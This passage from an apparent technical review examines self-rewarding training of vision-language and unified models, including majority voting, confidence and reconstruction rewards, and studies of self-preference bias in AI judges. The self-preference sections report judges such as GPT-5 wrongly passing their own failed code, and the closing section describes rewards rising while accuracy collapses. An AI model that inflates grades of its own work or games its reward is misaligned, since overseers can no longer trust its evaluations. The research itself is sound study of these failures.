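On MMR1, majority voting matched the known answers, and accuracy on the benchmark MathVista rose from 66.3% to 72.9%. With Geometry3K, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on another benchmark, MathVerse, fell from 43.83% to 42.46%. Majority voting beat the self-judging baseline on all three datasets, but the margin on Geometry3K was only 0.05 points, and the two methods used different training algorithms.

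When the model was given only the images and also generated the questions about them, majority voting produced averages between 52.16% and 52.67%.

Wei and colleagues explain the gains with a standard result about majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each output independently has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that more than half of ten outputs are right is then 85%. If each output has only a 30% chance of being right, that chance falls to 5%.

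Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive what this does to training when one correct answer competes with one wrong one. If p is the probability of the correct answer and the group has three outputs, their equation simplifies to

rate of change of p ∝ p² × (1 − p)² × (2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Majority voting therefore pushes the policy towards whichever answer it already prefers. Wei and colleagues found that this did harm when they trained on ThinkLite-11K, a dataset filtered to keep questions the model rarely gets right. Average accuracy fell from 49.47% to 44.11%.

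When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. For example, it wins if four of ten outputs are correct and the other six all give different answers. The vote can go wrong when many outputs share the same error. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly concludes that, for text-only models, self-generated labels can replace verification when the remaining errors are sparse and specific to individual prompts, but should fail when errors are shared, as with common misconceptions. In its experiments, training on known answers still led to more accurate majority answers, while training on voted answers mainly made single answers more reliable.

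The majority-vote reward does not by itself measure progress, because it rises whenever the outputs agree more, whether or not they are right. It rose steadily in Wei and colleagues' MMR1 run, but labelled benchmarks were needed to show that accuracy also rose.

Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare. Two pictures of a mug are never identical, and neither are two long descriptions. Confidence rewards avoid this problem by using the probabilities that the policy assigns to each possible next token. Yang and colleagues describe two such rewards from work on language models:

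r_entropy = −(mean entropy of the next-token distribution)

r_certainty = mean KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the next-token distribution

Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy reward of −0.33 and a certainty reward of 0.51. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.69 and 0. Both rewards are higher in the first case, even if the likely token is wrong.

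Zhang and colleagues' cooling factor, as defined in their main text, lowers the reward for very confident answers. A model can be highly confident because it has learned the answer or because it habitually gives the same empty reply, and the probabilities alone don't distinguish the two.

### Recovering the input from the output

After a unified model draws a picture from a prompt, it can calculate how likely it would have been to write that prompt after seeing the picture. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, use this idea for both generation and understanding. Their method, SUDER, has two rewards:

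R_generation = log P(prompt | generated picture) ÷ number of tokens in the prompt

R_understanding = log P(original picture | generated description) ÷ number of tokens in the picture

The second reward requires a model that assigns probabilities to image tokens, as Janus-Pro does. A description that mentions the red mug should make the original picture more likely than one that mentions only a desk.

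Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, use almost the same reward for generation. Their method, Generate via Understanding (GvU), takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the prompt's tokens:

R = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The following example uses invented probabilities and reduces the prompt to four words.

| Picture | "red" | "mug" | "left" | "laptop" | GvU | SUDER |
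|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.495 | −0.703 |
| Mug on the right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.350 | −1.050 |

SUDER's generation reward is the logarithm of GvU's, so the two always rank pictures in the same order. But the gaps between scores differ, which can change the advantages in GRPO. Both rewards need only one pass through the model, which doesn't have to write a verdict. Both also score every picture in a group against the same prompt, so an output gains nothing from being longer.

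Pan and colleagues call their reward token-level, but training uses a single number for each picture. When the prompt is long, one wrong relation in the picture has little effect on that number. If the prompt had 40 tokens and the mistake again cut one token's probability to a quarter of its value, the GvU reward would fall by only 3.4%. GRPO would enlarge this difference if the pictures were otherwise alike, but small changes in the probabilities of the other 39 tokens could easily hide it.

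To test whether the reward responds to details, Pan and colleagues removed words for number, colour or region from the prompts and scored the same pictures again. The reward fell each time, and it fell most when region words were removed. However, removing words also changes how predictable the rest of the sentence is, which weakens this evidence. Replacing "left" with "right" would be a more direct test.

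SUDER produced large gains on Janus-Pro-7B. Hong, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight outputs per input and trained the model on the best and worst using SimPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs. The following scores are from T2I-CompBench.

| Category | Janus-Pro-7B | With SUDER |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.643 | 0.782 |
| Shape | 0.349 | 0.579 |
| Texture | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Spatial relations | 0.206 | 0.252 |
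| Non-spatial relations | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| Complex prompts | 0.351 | 0.386 |

The average gain is 11.7 points, and almost all of it comes from colour, shape and texture. The training prompts came from the same benchmark's training set, so GenEval is a better test of whether the gain transfers. The GenEval score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and its counting score rose from 0.57 to 0.70.

The table seems to combine scores from two training runs. In a separate comparison, the colour and shape scores belong to a run that trained only generation, and the texture score belongs to a run that trained both tasks. The two runs' scores differ by about half a point at most, so this hardly affects the result.

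The model's score on LLaVABench, which tests open-ended answers about images, rose from 74.0 to 81.5. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for false claims about images, rose from 37.0 to 38.9. Four other image-understanding benchmarks changed by half a point or less. Training only the understanding direction lowered the colour score in generation from 0.643 to 0.531, so improvement in one direction doesn't automatically help the other.

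Pan and colleagues applied GvU to X-Omni, a unified model that writes image tokens and turns them into pixels with a separate diffusion component. They trained it with GRPO on 50,000 text prompts and no images. Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 on GenEval and from 84.08 to 85.68 on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. On GenEval++, a harder version scored by GPT-4.1, it rose from 0.282 to 0.404, but not every category improved. Scores on prompts that combined position and number rose from 0.150 to 0.525, while scores on those that tested only number fell from 0.500 to 0.400.

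Pan and colleagues also tested whether a model improves more when the gap between its understanding and generation is wider. They repeated the training on a weaker version of X-Omni that understood images about equally well but scored only 0.21 on GenEval. Its score rose by 0.29 (138%), to about 0.50, while the regular version's score rose by 0.13 (19%).

This fits the argument from the gap, but a model that starts at 0.21 also has more easy errors to correct. Despite its slightly better understanding, the weaker version finished well below the regular version's starting score of 0.68, so recognising errors was evidently not enough to close the gap in generation.

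### Scores for parts of a picture

In SRUM, Jin and colleagues' method, a unified model draws a picture, then scores the whole picture and each relevant region separately. The training algorithm can use the region scores to locate errors, which it couldn't do with a single score.

When SRUM has BAGEL, a unified multimodal model, grade its own images, an external segmentation model first proposes regions. BAGEL checks them, matches them to the objects in the prompt and gives each one a local score from −1 to 1, with a written reason. It also gives the whole image a global score for composition, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Because this version relies on an external tool to find the regions, it is not pure self-evaluation. With BLIP3o, another unified model, SRUM can use the model's own ability to locate objects.

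SRUM doesn't use GRPO. It trains the generator to reproduce its own saved pictures and uses the scores to decide how strongly to reproduce each region. One part of the loss multiplies the generator's squared error by the global score α and the local score R. A second part applies the same error everywhere, with a coefficient of 0.5, to keep the generator close to its existing pictures. If both parts average the error in the same way, the total weight on a region is

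weight = α × R + 0.5

A positive weight moves the generator towards the saved region, and a negative weight moves it away. For example, a picture might contain a well-drawn mug with a local score of 0.8 and a badly deformed laptop with a score of −0.9.

| Global score | Weight on the mug | Weight on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.22 | −0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Training discourages the deformed laptop when the global score is high, but when the score is low, the generator still learns to reproduce the laptop, though less strongly than the mug. Jin and colleagues rescaled the global score so that two negative scores could not multiply to a positive one. As a side effect, poor composition weakens criticism of individual objects. A negative local score discourages a region only if its product with the global score is below −0.5.

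The paper's abstract reports that BAGEL improved from 82.18 to 88.37 on T2I-CompBench, but only the second score was measured with a written reasoning step. SRUM training raised BAGEL's score from 82.18 to 86.55 without that step and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. BLIP3o improved from 84.66 to 85.75.

A large Qwen2.5-VL model produced these scores. The gains were smaller on the benchmark's traditional metrics. Without the reasoning step, BAGEL rose from 70.62 to 72.88 on colour and from 43.10 to 44.41 on complex prompts. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the older metrics, which often miss relations between objects. The difference could also arise because Qwen2.5-VL and BAGEL's own grader share some preferences.

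As a control, Jin and colleagues trained BAGEL on the same pictures without reward scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require reasoning, the original model scored 43.82, the control 45.37 and the SRUM model 46.75, so about half of the gain came from training on the model's own pictures without any reward. On GenEval, the average over the six categories was 0.847 for the original, 0.830 for the control and 0.853 for SRUM. The reward scores seem to make a real difference compared with the control, but on GenEval the improvement over the original model is tiny.

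### Answering without the picture

The most demanding construction tests whether the model's description of an image is good enough to replace it. In Li, Yu and colleagues' *Vision-SR1* (2025), a vision-language model first writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and its description and has to answer again:

r_visual = 1 if the answer from the description equals the known answer, otherwise 0

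For example, the question might be how many mugs stand to the left of a laptop, and the correct answer might be two. The description "a laptop with two mugs on its left and one on its right" lets the model answer correctly, so the reward is 1. The description "a desk with a laptop and some mugs" doesn't include the number on the left, so the model has to guess, and if it guesses three, the reward is 0.

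In Vision-SR1, the model writes the description and both answers, and fixed code compares each answer with a stored one to determine whether it is right. Training therefore requires a labelled answer for every question but no labelled descriptions. Without labelled answers, the code could only check whether the model's two answers agree, which would reward the model for making the same mistake twice.

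Even when the correct answer is known, passing the test doesn't guarantee that the description is faithful. A description that only states the answer passes, and so does one with false details irrelevant to the question. If the model can answer from general knowledge, it doesn't need a description.

Li, Yu and colleagues calculate separate advantages for the two passes, so that a correct first answer doesn't hide a poor description. They trained three models on about 47,000 questions and compared them with models trained on the same questions using only the answer reward. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

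| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from the ordinary answer reward, and the description test added 1.5 to 1.7 points. It added 3.5 points for MiMo-VL-7B. The paper's text compares the 52.2 with a baseline of 44.5, but that is an earlier model trained only on mathematics.

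On three further benchmarks for spatial reasoning and language shortcuts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5 with Vision-SR1 and 34.8 with the answer reward alone. Most of this difference came from OmniSpatial, where the score rose from 31.1 to 44.2.

The evidence that descriptions became more useful is less convincing. Li, Yu and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly but Gemini 2.5 Flash could not derive the answer from the model's description. For the 7B model, they report an average of 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it. But the seven benchmark rates in the same table have a simple average of 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, the simple average is 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it, so the reward may have helped a little.

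### Frozen and live graders

Self-evaluation methods differ in which version of the model does the grading. The grader can be frozen, with the weights from before training, or live, meaning that it is the current policy and its judgements can change with every update.

| Method | What supplies the score | Does it change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| SRUM | The understanding part of the starting model | No |
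| MM-UPT | The current policy's answers | Yes |
| GvU | The current policy's probabilities | Yes |
| SUDER, one model | The current policy's probabilities | Yes |
| SUDER, two models | A second model's probabilities | Yes, in alternate epochs |
| Vision-SR1 | The current policy's second answer, checked against a known one | Yes, after each batch |

SRUM saves all its scores before training starts, so the generator cannot change them. With a live grader, the average reward can rise because the outputs improve or because the grader starts giving higher scores to outputs of the same quality. If GvU's average reward rose from 0.04 to 0.06, for example, scoring a fixed set of old pictures again would help separate the two causes. If the old pictures' scores had also risen, part of the increase would come from the grader.

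GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly train a live grader to give higher scores. The grader changes because it shares weights with the policy. Majority voting links training and reward more closely, because reinforcing the most common answer makes it even more common in the next vote. Yang and colleagues found that long training of this kind can end in collapse.

A frozen grader has the opposite weakness. It cannot adapt as the policy changes, and the policy may begin to produce outputs that the grader can't judge reliably. Li, Yu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer self-evaluation by the current policy over fixed external signals. A live grader can also improve along with the policy, at least if training includes the understanding task.

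Hong, Zhang and colleagues tried an intermediate arrangement with two copies of Janus-Pro, one for generation and one for understanding. In each epoch they froze one copy and used it to score the other, then switched. Each copy did better at its own task than a single model that learned both. They conclude that a better grader provides better rewards. But some of the gain could come from each copy using all its weights for one task, rather than from the freezing.

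In Co-RL, Yang and colleagues use separately trained models that share no weights, and each model's majority answer becomes the label for another. The method still needs no known answers, but it is no longer self-evaluation. It raised the average accuracy of vision-language models by 1.6 to 4.4 points on four benchmarks and beat MM-UPT by 2.0 points. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will rarely reward itself for the right one, but a second model that doesn't make the same mistake can supply the correct label. Yang and colleagues found that models from different families shared fewer errors before training than models from the same family, and continued to disagree on more problems during training.

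## Do models favour their own outputs when they judge?

A model that grades its own work may approve a bad output because it misses the mistake or because it scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Researchers call the second tendency self-preference bias. A strong model that ranks its own answers above a weak model's is not necessarily biased, because its answers may be better.

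### Separating bias from quality

Most of the research concerns text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and then judge the summaries. When two models compared the same pair of summaries, each tended to choose its own, although they could not both be right. The judges also gave the lowest ratings to summaries written by people.

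These results show that some of the preference was unjustified, but not how much, because nobody had established which summary of each article was better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore used conversations in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They measure bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.52 for GPT-4. This was the highest value among the eight judges, three of which had negative values.

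This measure may still overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about seven out of eight of these comparisons, so the few it lost probably included many where the two answers were close in quality. Any judge would often disagree with people on those.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, model the problem explicitly. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias, which is zero for other models' answers. If δ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of its rival's, and b is the bias, then

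P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An unbiased "gold" judge would prefer the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between the biased judge's probability and the gold judge's. For two equally good answers, a bias of 0.5 raises the probability that the judge prefers its own answer from 50% to 62%. If its own answer is better by 2, the same bias raises the probability only from 88% to 92%.

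Three other language models vote on each pair to provide the gold judgment. These gold judges preferred Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 54.5% of cases. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3%, so it slightly underrated itself. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed slightly biased towards its own answers, because Llama preferred Qwen's in only 50.0% of cases. To check the gold judges, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers, and the people agreed with the gold judges on 74 of them.

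### Biased judges and poor judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Qwen2.5's DBG score was 41.7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion. However, a judge that guesses at random chooses its own answer half the time, so if its answer is better in only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score is 42 points without any self-preference.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this. They take cases in which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer and record the probability that the judge chooses its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability that the judge chooses that one. They count only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second as self-preference.

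They applied this control to the answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The trend with size reverses for Qwen2.5.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
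| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest models judged at close to chance and showed no particular preference for their own answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share of those errors that favoured their own answers grew with model size.

The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. No self-preference remained on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, however, Qwen2.5-72B still showed 19.3 points of self-preference after the control. The control could remove too much if the substitute answers came from related models that the judge also favours. With that reservation, it is the best evidence that most, but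 not all, of the reported self-preference was poor judgement.

This fits an earlier finding in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which used questions with known answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers, but mostly when those answers were right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether asking only objective questions removes the remaining self-preference. They used requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For each of 12 judges, they calculated the share of failed requirements that the judge wrongly marked as met. They then divided the share for the judge's own outputs by the average share for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

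On tests of code, eight of the 12 ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had by far the highest, at 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. Part of this comes from its skill at coding, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12. On simple writing instructions, the ratios were mostly just above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

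The bias is not universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children from language models, had several leading models judge answers that included their own. It found no strong tendency for judges to be more lenient towards their own model family.

### Self-preference in judging captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models favour their own outputs, using a method called Philautia-Eval (from the Greek word for self-love). Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, producing 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

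The raw averages are not comparable because some judges are more lenient than others (DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.819 on average and Molmo 0.490) and some models write better captions. To correct for both, Koyama and colleagues arrange the averages in a table with one row per captioning model and one column per judge. They first standardise each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in how strict the judges are and how widely they spread their scores. They then standardise each row in the same way, which removes differences in caption quality, as far as the judges agree on it.

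The following example uses three models and invented scores. Each cell shows the raw average, the value after the first step and the value after the second.

| Caption writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 0.50 → 0 → −1.41 | 0.80 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 → 0 → 0 | 0.60 → 1.22 → **1.22** | 0.60 → −1.22 → −1.22 |
| C | 0.70 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.40 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.70 → 0 → **1.41** |

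The self-scores are in bold on the diagonal. Model C has the highest because it ranks its own captions in the middle, while the other two judges rank them last. Model A ranks its own captions first, but its self-score is lower because model C also ranks them first.

In the real data, all 12 self-scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. If the scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. The scores are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

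With reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-score, 3.02, compared with 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.55 for GPT-4o. In a row of 12 values, no standardised score can exceed about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B is close to the maximum. But the self-score measures how far a judge stands out from the others relative to how much they disagree, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean that the model inflated its scores by a large amount. If, after the first step, 11 judges gave a model's captions exactly 0.50 and the model itself gave them 0.51, its self-score would be 3.3, the same as if it had given them 1.50.

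For the same reason, a single unusual judge can distort a whole row. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions so low (−3.25) that it increased the row's spread and lowered Qwen's self-score to 0.49. Without LLaVA-1.5, the self-score was 0.93.

Removing the reference captions also changed the self-scores, lowering Molmo's from 2.62 to 0.86 and raising DeepSeek-VL2's from 1.33 to 2.00. A human-written caption therefore doesn't reliably reduce the bias, even though it gives the judge something to compare with.

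Philautia-Eval has no independent measure of quality and relies on the judges' consensus. If all 12 judges overrated the same kind of caption, the second step would hide the error. The method also can't distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a repeated misreading of the image. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there, then gave its caption a perfect score. It may have favoured its own text or misread the image the same way both times. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used could help show which, by having Gemini score another model's caption with the same mistake.

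Koyama and colleagues tested only captions and say their results do not directly extend to other tasks, such as answering questions about images. Because captions are text, the study is also only indirect evidence about unified models that grade the images they generate.

### Model families and panels of judges

Some judges also favoured related models. Four of the 12 models are built on Qwen language models, and nine of the 12 ratings they gave one another were positive. Of the 495 possible groups of four models, this one had the second-highest number of positive ratings between members.

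LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image features to the language model. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and data cause the preference. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other, and OpenAI has not disclosed what data GPT-4o was trained on. Using a different model as the judge therefore does not guarantee that the judge is independent.

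A panel of judges can reduce both kinds of preference. Koyama and colleagues built one called POMMS, which combines scores from several vision-language models using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. Their preferred version uses GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Without reference captions, the 12 models gave their own captions scores from 0.86 to 3.03, while the panel's scores for the same models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. InternVL2.5-8B's score fell from 3.03 to 0.34.

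Some of this reduction follows from how bias is measured. Philautia-Eval measures distance from the average judge, and the combined score of five judges will usually be closer to that average than any single judge's score. Agreement with people is a better test, and the results there were mixed. The panel's rank correlation with human ratings was 56.4 on the Nebula benchmark, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o alone, but 59.0 on Flickr8k-Expert, compared with 61.5 for GPT-4o. Using the panel also requires running five models for every caption.

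Pombal and colleagues found similar limits with text. On the code tests, taking the majority vote of five judges lowered GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4. Some bias remains, partly because the judges share some errors.

### Why a judge might overrate its own text

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges overrate any text they find likely, whoever wrote it. They measure how likely a text is for a judge using perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words. If it gives every word a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every word 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for that model because it generates them by choosing likely words.

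To test this idea, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. In four of the six models tested, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. This is good evidence that familiarity contributes to the bias, but it doesn't cover GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexity values weren't available.

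Other results suggest that familiarity is not the whole cause. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs within the quarter that each judge found most likely. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should have been 1. It was 0.94 on writing instructions and 1.03 on medical conversations, but 1.48 on code. But the grouping is coarse, so a judge's own code may still have been the most familiar within that quarter.

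They also asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Panickssery and colleagues had already found that training a model to recognise its own summaries strengthened its preference for them. They argue that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. The two explanations may also overlap, since a model could "recognise" a text because it finds the words likely.

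Changing the style of the answers reduces the bias, which fits both explanations. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Koyama and colleagues adopt the familiarity explanation for captions but don't measure perplexity. With images, familiarity would also reflect the model's errors of perception. A model that wrongly identifies beehives in a picture will also assign a high probability to the word "beekeeper".

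### What a bias does inside a GRPO group

All these studies compare how a model judges its own outputs with how it judges other models' outputs. In GRPO, the policy produces every output in the group, so there are no other models' outputs to put at a disadvantage. Whether self-preference matters then depends on whether the bonus it gives varies within the group, as derived below from the advantage formula.

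Let qᵢ be the true quality of output i and bᵢ the bonus that the judge adds, so that the reward is qᵢ + bᵢ. With q̄ and b̄ as the group means,

advantage of output i = [(qᵢ − q̄) + (bᵢ − b̄)] ÷ standard deviation of all (q + b)

If every output gets the same bonus, bᵢ − b̄ is zero and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the bonus cancels however large it is. It doesn't cancel if it depends on how familiar each output is. In the table, the four outputs have qualities from 0.2 to 0.8, and the worst is the most familiar.

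| True quality | Advantage with no bonus or a constant one | Familiarity bonus | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.41 |
| 0.8 | +1.34 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The worst output now ranks first, and GRPO reinforces it. The best output has no direct effect on the update, and the second-best becomes less likely.

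These bonuses are deliberately large. Two outputs change places only if the worse one's bonus exceeds the better one's by more than the difference in quality. Halving the bonuses gives rewards of 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.8, which restores the correct order. If the familiar outputs are also the better ones, the bonuses don't change the order. This may often be the case for a policy already good at a task, but not for one with a habitual error.

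When the outputs in a group are equally good, even a tiny bonus determines which ones GRPO reinforces, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies it. *EFRame* (2025), which presents a training method for reasoning models, describes the same problem with rewards for length or format. If all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO may reinforce one of them merely for being shorter.

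A bonus for one output can also lower the advantages of the others. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) points out that one extreme score shifts the group mean and can reverse the signs of other advantages. If the worst output in the table received a bonus of 1.0 and the others received none, the mean reward would rise to 0.75. The output with quality 0.6 would then have a negative advantage, although its quality is above average.

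A judge's average self-preference is therefore a poor guide to the harm the judge would do in GRPO. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 3.02 would be harmless if the model gave all its own captions the same bonus, while a judge with a score near zero could still rank its own captions badly. The two proposed causes of self-preference would also affect GRPO differently. A bonus for authorship alone would be much the same for every output in a group and would mostly cancel, whereas a bonus for likely text would vary between outputs.

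This cancellation happens only in methods that compare outputs within a group. In SRUM, a unified model scores regions of its saved pictures, and those scores serve directly as weights. In the earlier example, a deformed laptop had a local score of −0.9 and a weight of −0.31, so training moved the generator away from it. A constant bonus of 0.5 would raise the local score to −0.4 and the weight to 0.14, so the generator would learn to reproduce the deformed laptop.

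### Experiments on training with one's own scores

A direct test would use questions with known answers and have the policy grade its own outputs during GRPO. The test would record each output's grade, its likelihood under the policy and whether its answer was right. If there were a familiarity bonus, likelier outputs would get higher grades even when comparing only right answers or only wrong ones. Existing training experiments cover only parts of this test.

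*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) comes closest. It trained language models on arithmetic with rewards derived from the policy's own answers and compared these with the rewards that the known answers would have given. The reward noise is the average absolute difference between the two. In the earlier geometry example, the policy answered 40 five times, 50 twice and 80 once. If 50 is correct, majority voting gives five wrong outputs a reward of 1 instead of 0 and two correct ones 0 instead of 1, so the noise is 7/8.

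With a single policy, reward noise accumulated during training, and a growing share of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. The rewards also stayed closely tied to the policy's confidence. This supports the idea that rewards can track an answer's probability under the policy at the expense of its correctness. But these rewards were computed from agreement or confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a model asked to judge answers would similarly favour its own.

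GRPO can favour likely outputs even without a biased judge. In a small simulation, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO mainly reinforced solutions that were already likely. On harder versions of the task, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed fell during training. Adding a reward for unlikely solutions largely removed the bias towards likely ones and improved this success rate. A familiarity bonus would add to GRPO's existing bias.

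Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and make training level off and degrade sooner, but they did not train any models to test this.

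## What happens when a model's verdict is optimised for a long time?

Rewards from a model's own votes or verdicts can raise accuracy early in training, as Wei and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the evidence on longer training comes from language models solving text-only mathematics problems. These experiments are useful for working out the mechanism, but a model that grades images may fail in other ways.

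### Why agreement rewards sharpen the policy

Suppose a policy answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and correctly 40% of the time. With enough outputs per question, the wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far a single step can then move the policy. They start from the usual objective with a KL penalty:

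expected reward − β × KL divergence from the current policy

The policy that maximises this objective has a known form. It multiplies each output's current probability by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Outputs with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their factor is e^(1/β). All other outputs have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the probability of the majority answer,

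new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is e, or about 2.72.

| Step | Odds of the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% | 3% |

If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have risen the same way, because the formula does not depend on correctness.

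The formula gives an upper limit, since one training update moves the policy only part of the way. When β is small, this limit is too loose to show how fast the policy will change. At β = 0.1, a single ideal step would take the wrong answer from 60% to more than 99.99%. In a proof that assumes the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every step, He and colleagues conclude that this probability approaches 100% in the long run, while the different solutions that lead to the answer keep their relative probabilities. A probability that rises at every step could still level off below 100%, so the result is most secure for ideal steps.

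Confidence rewards involve no vote, but He and colleagues show that these rewards also concentrate probability on the answers a policy already favours. They trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a confidence reward on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer.

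Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong outputs, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were favourable choices, and the result does not show that the benefit is common.

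### How training fails

In larger text-only runs, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on known answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of outputs per question, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable settings they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

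| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
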